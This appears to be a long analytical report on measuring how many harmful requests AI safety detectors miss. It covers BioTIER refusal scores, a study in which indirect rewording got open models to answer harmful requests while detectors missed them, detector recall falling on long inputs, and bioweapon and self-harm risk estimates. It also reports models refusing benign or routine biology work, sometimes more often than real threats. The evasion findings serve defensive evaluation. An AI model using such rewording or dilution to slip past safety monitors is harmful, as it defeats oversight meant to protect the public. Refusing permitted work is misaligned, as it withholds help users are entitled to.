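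An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate is enough to make the estimate useless. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 reliably labeled harmless messages, and the estimate could still fall anywhere from zero to double the true value.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports that a text search had already selected, about 78% of which were real cases. According to the study, when only about one report in 1,000 is a real case, false positives will outnumber real cases and make the corrected count meaningless unless the false-positive rate is almost zero.

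*Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), another study of crash reports, cites Forman (2008) as showing that this kind of correction can recover prevalence reliably even when a classifier is poor at judging individual records and positive cases are rare. This more hopeful finding is compatible with the earlier one, because the correction works with a bad classifier as long as the operator knows its error rates precisely, and rarer events require more precision. The study also describes an alternative that repeatedly adjusts the estimated prevalence until it best fits the classifier's scores. This method is dependable only when there are few categories and the scores match real probabilities.

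An error in the labelling model's assumed recall also distorts the estimated recall of the detector under test. If the operator assumes that the labelling model catches 90% of harmful messages, but it catches only 60% on live traffic, the estimated prevalence will be about a third too low. A detector that really catches 60% of harmful messages will then appear to catch 90%.

### Test sets with known labels

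Measuring recall on live traffic can take millions of labels because harmful events are rare, so developers often rely on test sets, which are collections of examples whose correct labels they already know. Half of the examples in a test set can be harmful, so hundreds or thousands of labels are enough.

Suppose a detector catches 96 of 100 harmful messages in a test set. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, runs from about 90% to 98% at 95% confidence. The miss rate could therefore be from 1.6% to 9.8%, a sixfold range. At that range of miss rates, a detector would miss about 21,000 to 129,000 of the estimated 1.31 million ChatGPT messages a day with signs of suicidal thoughts.

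If the detector caught 960 of 1,000, the range would narrow to less than twofold. By the rule of three, a detector would have to catch about 3,000 harmful examples without a miss to show that its recall is at least 99.9%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the test messages are a random sample of the harmful messages people send, but developers usually have good reasons to choose test messages differently. OpenAI created its "Production Benchmarks", which test how the model itself responds, because earlier tests had become too easy to show progress. It built them around real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

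OpenAI tests its detectors for biological and cyber misuse on borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from live traffic, conversations its investigators want caught, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hasn't yet seen in use. Subject experts check the examples.

A mixture like this can overstate or understate recall on live traffic. Borderline cases are harder than average, so they lower the estimate. But if some examples come from conversations that earlier detectors flagged, the set will contain too many of the harmful events that detectors are good at finding, which raises it. Synthetic examples are limited to what somebody thought of. Only a sample of live traffic can show whether the overall estimate is too high or too low.

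Difficult test sets are still useful for comparing versions, although they don't predict the size of an improvement very well. In October 2025, OpenAI published both test results and production estimates for an update to GPT-5. For conversations with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the share of answers that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped from 73% to 8% in the test, an 89% reduction. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in live traffic. For emotional attachment, the reductions were 94% in the test and about 80% in live traffic. For self-harm, the reduction was slightly smaller in the test (61%) than in live traffic (65%). These numbers measure the model's answers, but a detector's test results could mislead in the same way.

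### BioTIER

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has built a public test of this kind called BioTIER. It measures whether an AI system refuses dangerous questions about biology and answers harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). Each prompt went through three rounds of review and entered the set only if the reviewers agreed on it.

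Of these prompts, 249 concern the most dangerous topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Another 149 concern research that could be misused but that verified scientists may need. A system open to the general public should refuse both kinds. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many touch on risky subjects by design.

The researchers give a model each prompt ten times. They count a refusal if the developer's filter blocks the request, or if at least two of three AI judges rate the answer as lacking the substance the user asked for. A BioTIER score therefore measures the model and its filters together. It is not a detector's recall, or the recall on only the requests the model would otherwise answer, which a later section discusses.

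| | Refused, of requests designated for refusal | Answered, of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguarded configuration | 82.9% | 95.3% |

According to OpenAI, SecureBio tested the two models and found that the share of dangerous requests that got through fell from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Astra still ranks below the best models, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says have refusal rates over 90%. Among the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, at 96.4%, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts.

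The share of dangerous biology requests from the public that Astra answers may differ from 17.1%, because BioTIER's prompts differ from real use. Nearly three-quarters of them are meant to be refused, and more than a third of those concern research that is legitimate for some scientists. Real users may ask about these topics in very different proportions. The test also asks each question directly in a single message, while a determined user could try jailbreaks or spread a request over a long conversation. The score doesn't measure whether an answer was accurate or detailed enough to help anyone. The 4.7% may not match real use either, because harmless prompts close to dangerous subjects are harder than an ordinary homework question.

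Estimated recall depends heavily on the choice of test topics. The four models with the highest refusal rates all did badly on one theme, which SecureBio doesn't name for safety reasons. This theme accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that these models answered, and they answered up to 83% of the prompts in it. If most dangerous requests in live traffic concerned this theme, a system that refuses about 95% of the test prompts could refuse fewer than one in five of those requests.

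Scores also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, weeks after their first tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15, Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's had held steady. Gemini's filter, which had blocked none of the prompts in the first test, now accounted for almost all of its refusals. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these changes as evidence that developers modify their safeguards after release, so anyone relying on such a score needs to know the test date.

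Whether models refuse dangerous requests more often than harmless ones can depend on how the test is built. In BioTIER, even the most cautious models refused far more of the dangerous prompts than of the harmless ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave AI agents a mixture of routine research tasks and constructed threats, and nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the threats.

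### When reviewers disagree

All of these methods depend on people, or programs that people have checked, to decide what is harmful. Even experts often disagree about sensitive conversations. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when they rated ChatGPT's answers in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide.

The clinicians were judging whether the model's answer was desirable, not whether the user's message showed signs of risk. They might agree more or less when labeling test data for a detector, but the numbers give a sense of how much qualified people can disagree.

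Suppose every case has a correct label and two reviewers make mistakes independently, at the same rate for harmful and harmless cases. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 71–77% would then mean that each reviewer is right about 82–87% of the time.

Suppose a perfect detector is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, labelled by one reviewer who is right 85% of the time. The reviewer marks 425 of the harmful conversations as harmful, along with 75 of the harmless ones. The detector flags the 425 and correctly ignores the 75, so its measured recall is 85%. A detector could score higher only by flagging harmless conversations that the reviewer mislabelled. A developer might spend months trying to fix the detector when the errors are in the labels.

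Labelling errors distort recall estimates far more when harmful events are rare. Suppose a million messages include 500 harmful ones, and reviewers are right 99% of the time. They would correctly mark 495 messages as harmful, but they would also mark nearly 10,000 harmless ones as harmful. Measured against those labels, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of about 5%. In the sample of 30 million unflagged messages described above, reviewers who wrongly marked one harmless message in 10,000 would report about 3,000 misses even if there were none.

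Having other reviewers check every apparent miss would remove most of these false alarms. A majority vote among three reviewers, each right 85% of the time, would be right about 94% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Voting takes three times as many reviews, and it helps less when a message is ambiguous, because the same wording may mislead all three reviewers.

BioTIER includes only prompts on which its reviewers reached consensus. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous cases that a detector has to handle in live traffic, especially in conversations about self-harm.

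Another option is to keep the disputed cases and report them separately. Suppose a detector catches 97 of 100 conversations that all three reviewers consider harmful, and 70 of another 100 that only two reviewers consider harmful. Its recall is 97% if harm requires all three reviewers to agree, and 83.5% if two are enough. Counting the disputed cases raises the miss rate from 3% to 16.5%, more than five times as high.

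## Which harmful events are missed

A developer who knows a detector's recall precisely still doesn't know which harmful events it misses. Detectors tend to miss particular kinds of events, often the ones that the model itself handles badly. If the misses were instead a random sample of all harmful events, a detector with 90% recall would stop about 90% of the harm, assuming every flagged event was stopped.

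### Recall on the requests a model would answer

If a detector misses a request for help with a weapon and the model refuses it anyway, the user gets nothing dangerous. The misses that matter most are the ones the model would answer. Recall on answered requests is the share of those that the detector flags, and it determines how many harmful answers get through:

unflagged harmful answers = harmful requests × share the model would answer × (1 − recall on those requests)

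Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive, of which the model would refuse 900 and answer 100. Suppose also that the detector flags 855 of the 900 and 45 of the 100, so its overall recall is 90%. If the misses were random, about 10 of the 100 would get through, but 55 do. Estimating harmful answers from overall recall can also give a number that is too high. A detector that flagged all 100 and only 800 of the 900 would have the same 90% recall and let no harmful answers through.

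The measure works better for weapons than for self-harm. A model may respond well to someone who hints at suicide, but if the detector misses the hint, that person doesn't see the helpline banner.

### Indirect wording

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures recall on requests that the model answers, using 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, each in three versions. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version names the action in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies the aim. AI models wrote the new versions, and two AI judges checked that each still asked for the same thing. Two people who reviewed 100 of the requests agreed in at least 97% of cases.

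Karne gave each version to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, eight times and counted the version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered a softer one.

Softer questions still often got harmful answers. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests. Human reviewers rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers as harmful.

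Karne then tested seven detectors on the same requests. Four were open models that read the text of the request, and three used the target model's internal computations. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages.

| Detector | Flagged, all blunt requests | Flagged, indirect requests the model refused | Flagged, indirect requests the model answered | Missed, of the 344 |
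|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every detector was worse at catching the indirect requests that the model answered than the ones it refused. For Llama Guard 3, the difference was more than sixfold. Qwen3Guard also had this problem with direct requests, flagging 89% of them overall but only 69% of the 71 that the model answered. At its overall miss rate, it would have missed about 8 of those 71, but it missed about 22.

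Standard test scores can fail to reveal these misses. One common score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. WildGuard had a high AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, but at the chosen threshold it missed more than half of those that the model answered. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) also reports a high score for WildGuard, an average F1 of 88.0 out of 100 on five sets of prompts. F1 combines precision and recall, and it gives equal credit for catching a harmful prompt whether or not a model would have refused it.

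The refused requests might be more severe than the answered ones, and so easier to detect. Karne checked this by splitting the results into eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four text detectors, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in every category. For violence and weapons, it was 1.84 times as high, although for gpt-oss-safeguard alone the difference was only 7%. The categories are broad, so refused and answered requests in the same category could still differ in severity.

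A second open model, Qwen3-32B, gave similar results. It answered 482 of the indirect requests. It refused 470 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly, and the best text detector missed 195 of these.

These miss rates may not apply to a commercial service. The requests are single English messages from public test sets, and one procedure produced all the rewrites. Both target models are open models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own detectors. The tested detectors also judge only the request. Anthropic's system, described earlier, checks the answer as well, and a harmful answer may be easy to recognize even when the request was vague.

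The study also provides little evidence on the two areas where a miss could matter most. The rewriting model refused to process 29 requests, mostly biological, so Karne had to leave them out. Self-harm isn't one of the study's eight categories. A similar weakness there seems plausible, because people in distress often hint at what they mean.

### Why a second detector may miss the same requests

Karne attributes this to both the model and the detectors treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. When the same request is worded more softly, the model is more likely to answer it and the detectors are less likely to flag it.

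An experiment on Qwen3Guard supports this. Karne calculated the average difference between the detector's internal activity on blunt requests and on indirect ones, then added that difference to its activity as it processed indirect requests, leaving the text unchanged. The detector then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the target model answered, up from 26%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, but a difference calculated entirely from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. Karne considers the results consistent with the explanation but not proof of it, since the experiment covers one detector and one kind of intervention.

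If detectors share this weakness, running two together may help less than expected. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven detectors, counting a request as flagged if either detector flagged it. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair also raised more false alarms, flagging 1.8% of ordinary messages. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was loosened to flag the same share of ordinary messages, it missed 116 requests on its own, 8 more than the pair.

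When Karne held each pair to a combined false-positive rate of 1%, no pair beat the best single detector. The best missed 163 requests, and all seven detectors together missed 184. Averaging two detectors' scores beat the best single detector for only one pair, which missed 133.

Part of the reason is that 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict, but the excess was fairly small. Even if the best pair's errors had been independent, it would have missed about 149 of the 344 requests, hardly fewer than the 153 missed by one detector. The limit on false positives matters more, because each detector in a pair needs a higher threshold to leave room for the other's false alarms.

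The 344 requests are also hard for all seven detectors. The detectors' errors overlap much more across all harmful requests, because nearly all the detectors catch the blunt requests and often miss the indirect ones. This kind of dependence makes capture–recapture overstate recall.

In all these pairs, both detectors check every request. A later section covers cascades.

### Retraining on different wordings

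Karne also tried to remove the weakness by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, then tested it on the other 197. The target model answered 105 of the test requests in their indirect form, and the original detector caught 24% of those.

| Harmful training examples | Harmless training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | False positives on harmless indirect messages |
|---|---|---|---|
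| None (original detector) | None | 24% | 0.6% |
| Original wording | Ordinary messages | 42% | 0.2% |
| All three wordings | Ordinary messages | 98% | 16.1% |
| All three wordings | All three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

The detector learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm because only the harmful training examples used it. Adding harmless examples in the same three styles removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall.

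The retrained detector flagged 9.4% of harmless messages that contain violent words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, up from 0.4% before retraining. A further version, trained on additional harmless examples with such words and penalized for changing its scores on harmless text, reduced this to 4.8% while keeping recall at about 88%.

Another approach, training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, made the detector miss more indirect requests. When Karne added 1,350 of these prompts to the training data with original wording, recall on the answered indirect requests fell to about 4%. The added prompts were mostly indirect, so the detector learned to classify indirect wording as safe.

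The 89% probably overstates the gain on live traffic, because the same procedure generated the training and test examples. On 24 other collections of harmful prompts, average recall rose from 44% to 55%, a useful improvement that still leaves nearly half of those prompts unflagged.

### Subtle cases and bystanders

A study of a commercial service also found lower recall on subtle wording, though the difference was much smaller. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a tool for platforms with young users that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. AI models wrote all 2,332 test cases, which cover six categories, not including weapons or self-harm. The service flagged 93.6% of overt harmful cases and 88.2% of subtle ones, so the miss rate nearly doubled, from 6.4% to 11.8%.

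Recall depended more on who was speaking. The service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators, 89.9% of those from victims describing ongoing harm, and only 63.6% of reports from third parties. If a self-harm detector had the same weakness, it would often miss a message from someone worried about a friend. Anthropic's self-harm detection deliberately covers such messages, but the company's published description doesn't include recall for them.

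Some of the lowest recall was for harm that builds gradually. The service caught 58.8% of "love bombing" cases, in which a scammer overwhelms someone with affection, and 66.7% of cases of rumours and social exclusion. In cases like these, the sender may not yet have asked for anything. Each figure is based on only 21 to 37 cases.

Some harmful events are missed even though the detector scores them correctly. In the English gambling cases, every harmful case scored higher than every harmless one, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. With the same model, a different rule for turning scores into actions could have caught every harmful case in this test set without a false alarm. The indirect requests in Karne's study are harder to catch because their scores overlap with those of harmless messages, and a looser threshold still missed some of them.

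An operator's settings can also cause misses. In a further test, Tuzhykov labelled 144 of the conversations as coming from a helpline, and recall on the harmful ones fell from 92.9% to 87.6%. Tuteliq warns in its documentation that this label can make the service's response less urgent, presumably because a counsellor is already present. The company had also updated the service between the two tests, so the label may not have caused the whole drop.

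Decisions near a threshold can depend partly on chance. Tuzhykov ran the whole test three times on the same version, and 3.2% of cases got a different decision in at least one run.

The service's overall recall is less certain than these comparisons. It caught 93.6% of harmful cases written by Claude and 89.5% of those written by Gemini, but only 19 of 28 written by Qwen, another model family. Messages written by people could be easier or harder to catch. The funding also matters when judging the results, because ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study after Tuteliq's maker engaged it to do so. Tuzhykov reports, however, that the maker could correct only factual errors.

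### Language

Tuzhykov found no sign that the service missed more harmful events in Ukrainian than in English. Recall was 88.6% for English, 92.6% for text originally written in Ukrainian, and between 95% and 100% for text that mixed Ukrainian with Russian or English. Of the 238 cases with both an English version and a Ukrainian translation, the service classified four correctly only in English and seven only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

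The false-positive rate was 4.3% for original Ukrainian text and 1.3% for English. All of these errors involved harmless messages that closely copied harmful ones, so the difference may be due to the examples rather than the language. The mixed-language groups had fewer than 100 cases each. A result for one service and one language also can't establish that detectors work equally well in languages with less training data.

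### Long inputs

Recall falls much more when the harmful part is a small piece of a long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful examples inside neutral Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 versions of open detectors, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs.

| Detector | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 1,024 words | Recall at 4,096 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
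|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |

The share of harmless texts that the detectors correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average, so an operator that checked only false alarms would see little change while the detectors lost most of their recall.

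Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Between the shortest and longest inputs, recall fell from 85% to 68% with these copies and from 76% to 25% with neutral filler. Most of the loss with filler therefore came from the harmful part being a small share of the text.

Other kinds of detectors can have the same problem. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found that one version of kNNGuard had an AUROC of 0.554 on long prompts, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Adapting it to long text raised the AUROC to 0.828 without retraining.

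Checking a long text in smaller pieces also helps. Chen and colleagues report that this improved the average result of six detectors by 22% across five test sets. But it can miss self-harm and violence, where the danger may be visible only from the whole conversation, so a service might need to check both the pieces and the full text.

These losses may not carry over to real conversations, which don't bury harmful messages in encyclopedia articles. In Tuzhykov's test, the commercial service caught 92.7% of harmful single messages and 87.7% of harmful conversations, a much smaller drop than in the Wikipedia test. The Wikipedia test is probably closer to an AI agent reading long files, where a few dangerous lines may sit among thousands of ordinary ones.

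Models may also become less reliable as conversations get longer. *SafeMT* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text generally gave more harmful responses in dialogues with more turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that answered safely at first did not always do so later, when the user kept pursuing a harmful goal, though it did not attribute the decline to length alone. If the model and the detector both do worse late in a conversation, the detector's misses will again occur where the model is most likely to answer.

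### Biology and other specialist subjects

A general-purpose detector may miss technical danger even in a short request. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested two such detectors on 631 requests to design toxic proteins and 300 requests about harmless proteins. They also trained their own detector, BioSafe-Guard, starting from a language model built on biomedical papers.

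| Detector | Toxin requests blocked | Harmless protein requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | about 25% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | about 84% | 11.3% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 1.0% |

The figures for toxin requests are close to each detector's own recall, because the tests used Llama-3.1-8B, which refused almost none of the requests by itself. BioSafe-Guard had an advantage because its 600 training examples came from the same protein database as the test prompts, though they included none of those prompts. Most test prompts used one English template, so recall on more varied requests could be lower.

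In this test, average recall was a fairly good guide to the remaining risk. Llama Guard 3 let through about 16% of the toxin requests. Quan and colleagues also measured how often the models produced protein sequences that software judged both plausible and toxic. Llama Guard 3 cut that rate to about 15% of its earlier level for Gemini 3 Flash and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, almost exactly what we would expect if it missed requests at random. This differs from Karne's result, perhaps because the toxin requests resemble one another and both models answered nearly all of them. The sequences are only predicted to be toxic, because nobody made or tested the proteins.

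Detectors that check answers also struggle in biology, because a dangerous answer may be a string of letters representing a protein. Of five language models tested as judges, the best recognized only 17.5% of the sequences that had passed the software checks.

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports much worse results on harder material. The company tested six open detectors on 33 constructed threats and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but also blocked 55% of the routine tasks. Nemotron caught 9% of the threats and blocked 12% of the routine tasks. Because the test included only 33 threats, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% figure is about 59% to 87%.

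Many of the threats were hidden in technical data, such as genetic sequences, that LatchBio pasted into the prompt. Some of the misses may therefore be due to long or unusual input as well as a poor grasp of biology. The categories that Llama Guard 4 assigned also suggest that it misinterpreted the tasks. It applied its weapons category to legitimate research 34 times and to threats only three times, and it flagged many of the threats under a category meant for the abuse of computer code.

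*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper behind that test, likewise found that frontier models failed to recognize many concealed threats. Agents that could reason about the biology sometimes found threats that simpler filters had missed. The paper doesn't independently support the blog post, because LatchBio was involved in both. Quan and colleagues provide separate evidence that general-purpose detectors can do badly in biology, though one of them can catch most requests when the danger is obvious.

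Recall also varies by subject in cybersecurity, and the hardest subject differs between detectors. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), the larger version of Llama Guard 3 caught 74% of harmful malware requests and 83% of harmful phishing requests, with almost no false positives. ShieldGemma caught 36% of the malware requests but only 14% of the phishing requests. WildGuard caught 99% of the harmful phishing requests but also flagged 49% of the harmless ones, which would make it hard to use in practice.

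A lack of training data may explain some of these gaps. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) combined 24 public datasets and found too few weapons examples to support a separate category. It kept self-harm as a separate category, although that also had few examples. Developers with live traffic can collect more, but the easiest examples to find are those their detectors already catch.

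### People who adapt

Most of these tests use fixed requests, but people looking for help with weapons can change their approach after a refusal. When Quan and colleagues tested BioSafe-Guard on requests worded to conceal their purpose, its recall fell from 98.9% to 92.0%, so the share it missed rose about sevenfold, from 1.1% to 8.0%. A determined person who can see what gets blocked may lower recall further, so a fixed test can easily overstate how well a detector will perform against the people it is most important to stop.

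## From a missed message to actual harm

Most missed messages harm nobody, because the model may refuse the request anyway or the user may do nothing with the answer. To convert a count of misses into an amount of harm, a service has to estimate how often each happens.

### The residual-harm formula

Residual harm is the harm that still occurs after all safeguards have acted. For missed events:

residual harm = expected misses × chance that the model answers harmfully × chance that harm follows × severity − harm that would have happened anyway

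Each chance depends on the step before it. For example, the chance of a harmful answer has to be calculated for the messages the detector missed, where it can be much higher than for harmful messages in general. In the earlier illustrative example of 1,000 requests, the model would answer 10% of all requests but 55% of the 100 that the detector missed. Severity is the average harm when harm occurs.

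In the earlier table, a weapons detector with an assumed recall of 90% misses 9,600 messages a year. If the model answers 10% of them harmfully, it gives 960 harmful answers a year. If one in a million such answers led to an attack, and an attack killed a million people on average, the expected toll would be 960 deaths a year. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be about one death a year. Both probabilities are assumptions, and testing the detector can't establish which is closer to the truth.

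How much harm to subtract because it would have happened anyway depends on the comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies define dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were with today's rival chatbots, much of the harm would be subtracted, and every company could excuse its misses by pointing to the others. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it attributes to a company some harm it could not have prevented alone.

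### The chance of a harmful answer

Developers can measure how often a model answers harmfully, but the result depends heavily on the prompts they use. In 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent answered 100.0% of the standard self-harm prompts safely. On the harder Production Benchmarks, 9.2% of its answers were unsafe in conversations about self-harm intent, and 5.3% were unsafe in conversations about self-harm instructions.

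At the June 2025 volume and an assumed recall of 90%, a detector would miss about 131,000 messages a day that show signs of suicidal thoughts. If the model answered 9.2% of them unsafely, as it did on the Production Benchmarks, there would be about 12,000 unsafe answers a day. That is probably far too high, because OpenAI deliberately made those benchmarks difficult. Using the rate from the standard test would give almost none. Running the model on a sample of messages that the detector missed would give a better estimate.

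### Weapons

An attack with a biological weapon has several stages, all of which have to succeed. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a novice had a 30% chance at each of five stages, the overall chance would be 0.24%. If a model raised the chance to 90% at two of the stages, the overall chance would rise ninefold, to 2.2%, but most attempts would still fail at the other three.

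According to Anterola and colleagues, language models mainly lower information barriers, while several stages depend on physical access or hands-on skill. An attacker would probably need many useful answers and might still fail in the laboratory. However, OpenAI's threat analysis identifies "critical" steps, where failure would significantly slow an attacker or stop the attempt, so one missed answer about such a step could matter more than fifty about background biology.

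OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people with STEM backgrounds outside biology answer questions about making two biological agents. Average scores were 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect, and each quiz lasted an hour. In its first update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the evidence on AI help with biological weapons limited and contested, and warns that laboratory evaluations may not capture the complexity of real weapons development.

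For the chance and size of an attack, the available numbers are mostly expert judgements. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the annual risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. He multiplied six quantities:

- how many people have a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus
- the share whom the authorities would not catch or stop
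- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti put the risk at 0.15% a year without advanced AI help. He estimated it would rise to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and could also help plan attacks. These figures assume no further safeguards.

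Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90% interval for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000. A few very bad outcomes account for much of the expected harm. In most years nobody would die, but one epidemic might kill millions.

A service could therefore miss dangerous requests for a decade without any consequences, so a clean record is weak evidence that its safeguards work. If the annual risk of such an epidemic were 1.0%, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90%. At an annual risk of 0.15%, it would be 98.5%.

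Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's work and gave similar estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts, whose median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. The rough agreement makes it somewhat less likely that the estimates reflect one person's unusual views, but everyone drew on the same thin evidence, so they could all be wrong for the same reasons.

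Active Site ran a randomized trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their predicted likelihood of an outbreak after seeing the results. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, an outbreak would be only twice as likely. If they are right, harm rises more slowly than the help AI provides.

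### Self-harm

A single exchange may be enough to lead to self-harm if someone already in crisis asks the model for a method and receives one. Each event usually harms only one person and those close to them, so the number of people missed is a better guide to total harm than it is for weapons, where a few extreme events dominate.

A miss can also matter when the model's answer is perfectly good, because the person may not be offered help. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs of risk. If the automated systems miss the signs, the contact presumably hears nothing. The residual-harm formula begins with a harmful answer, so this kind of loss needs its own calculation:

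harm from help not offered = people missed × chance that the help would have prevented harm × severity

At an assumed recall of 90%, a detector would miss 180,000 people a week out of the 1.8 million estimated earlier. If we assume that a banner or an alert would have prevented serious harm for one in 100,000 of them, the misses would account for about two cases a week. If we assume one in 1,000, they would account for 180.

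Measuring the real rate would be difficult. A service could compare people who saw a banner with people the detector missed, but the first group would include more people who had stated their intentions plainly, who might have been at greater risk from the start. Randomly withholding the banner would solve that problem but be hard to justify.

Whether failing to offer help counts as residual harm again depends on the baseline. A person who gets a good answer but no banner may be no worse off than in a world without chatbots, but they have lost a chance of help they would have had with a service that missed no one.

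### The chance of escaping detection repeatedly

A person who sends several harmful messages gives the detector several chances. If recall is the same for every message and the misses are independent, the chance that the detector flags none of *k* messages is:

chance of escaping = (1 − recall)^k

If a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages, one person in ten goes undetected after one message, but only one in 100,000 after five. This suggests that even a mediocre classifier will catch nearly everyone who keeps sending them.

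The formula can be badly wrong because detectors find some people much harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the people word their messages so that the detector catches each one 99% of the time, and the other half write in a way that it catches only 30% of the time. Average recall is 64.5%, which suggests that (1 − 0.645)^5, or about 0.6%, would escape over five messages. But each half has to be calculated separately:

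0.5 × 0.01^5 + 0.5 × 0.70^5 = 8.4%

The true figure is 15 times the estimate, and almost everyone who escapes is in the half that is harder to catch. The table continues the same illustrative example.

| Messages per person | Escape chance calculated from average recall | True escape chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 24.5% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 1.4% |
| 20 | practically 0% | 0.04% |

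The two columns match for one message, so a test on single messages wouldn't reveal the problem. After the first message, about 99% of the people who have escaped detection are in the harder half, so the detector's chance of catching one of them on the next message is 31% rather than 64.5%.

When people send more than one message, differences in their miss rates raise the share who escape detection entirely above the estimate based on the average miss rate. For *k* messages, raising each person's miss rate to the power *k* and then averaging gives a higher result than raising the average miss rate to that power, unless everyone has the same miss rate. In the worst case, the detector either recognizes a person's way of writing every time or never does. With a recall of 90%, a tenth of people would escape however many messages they sent.

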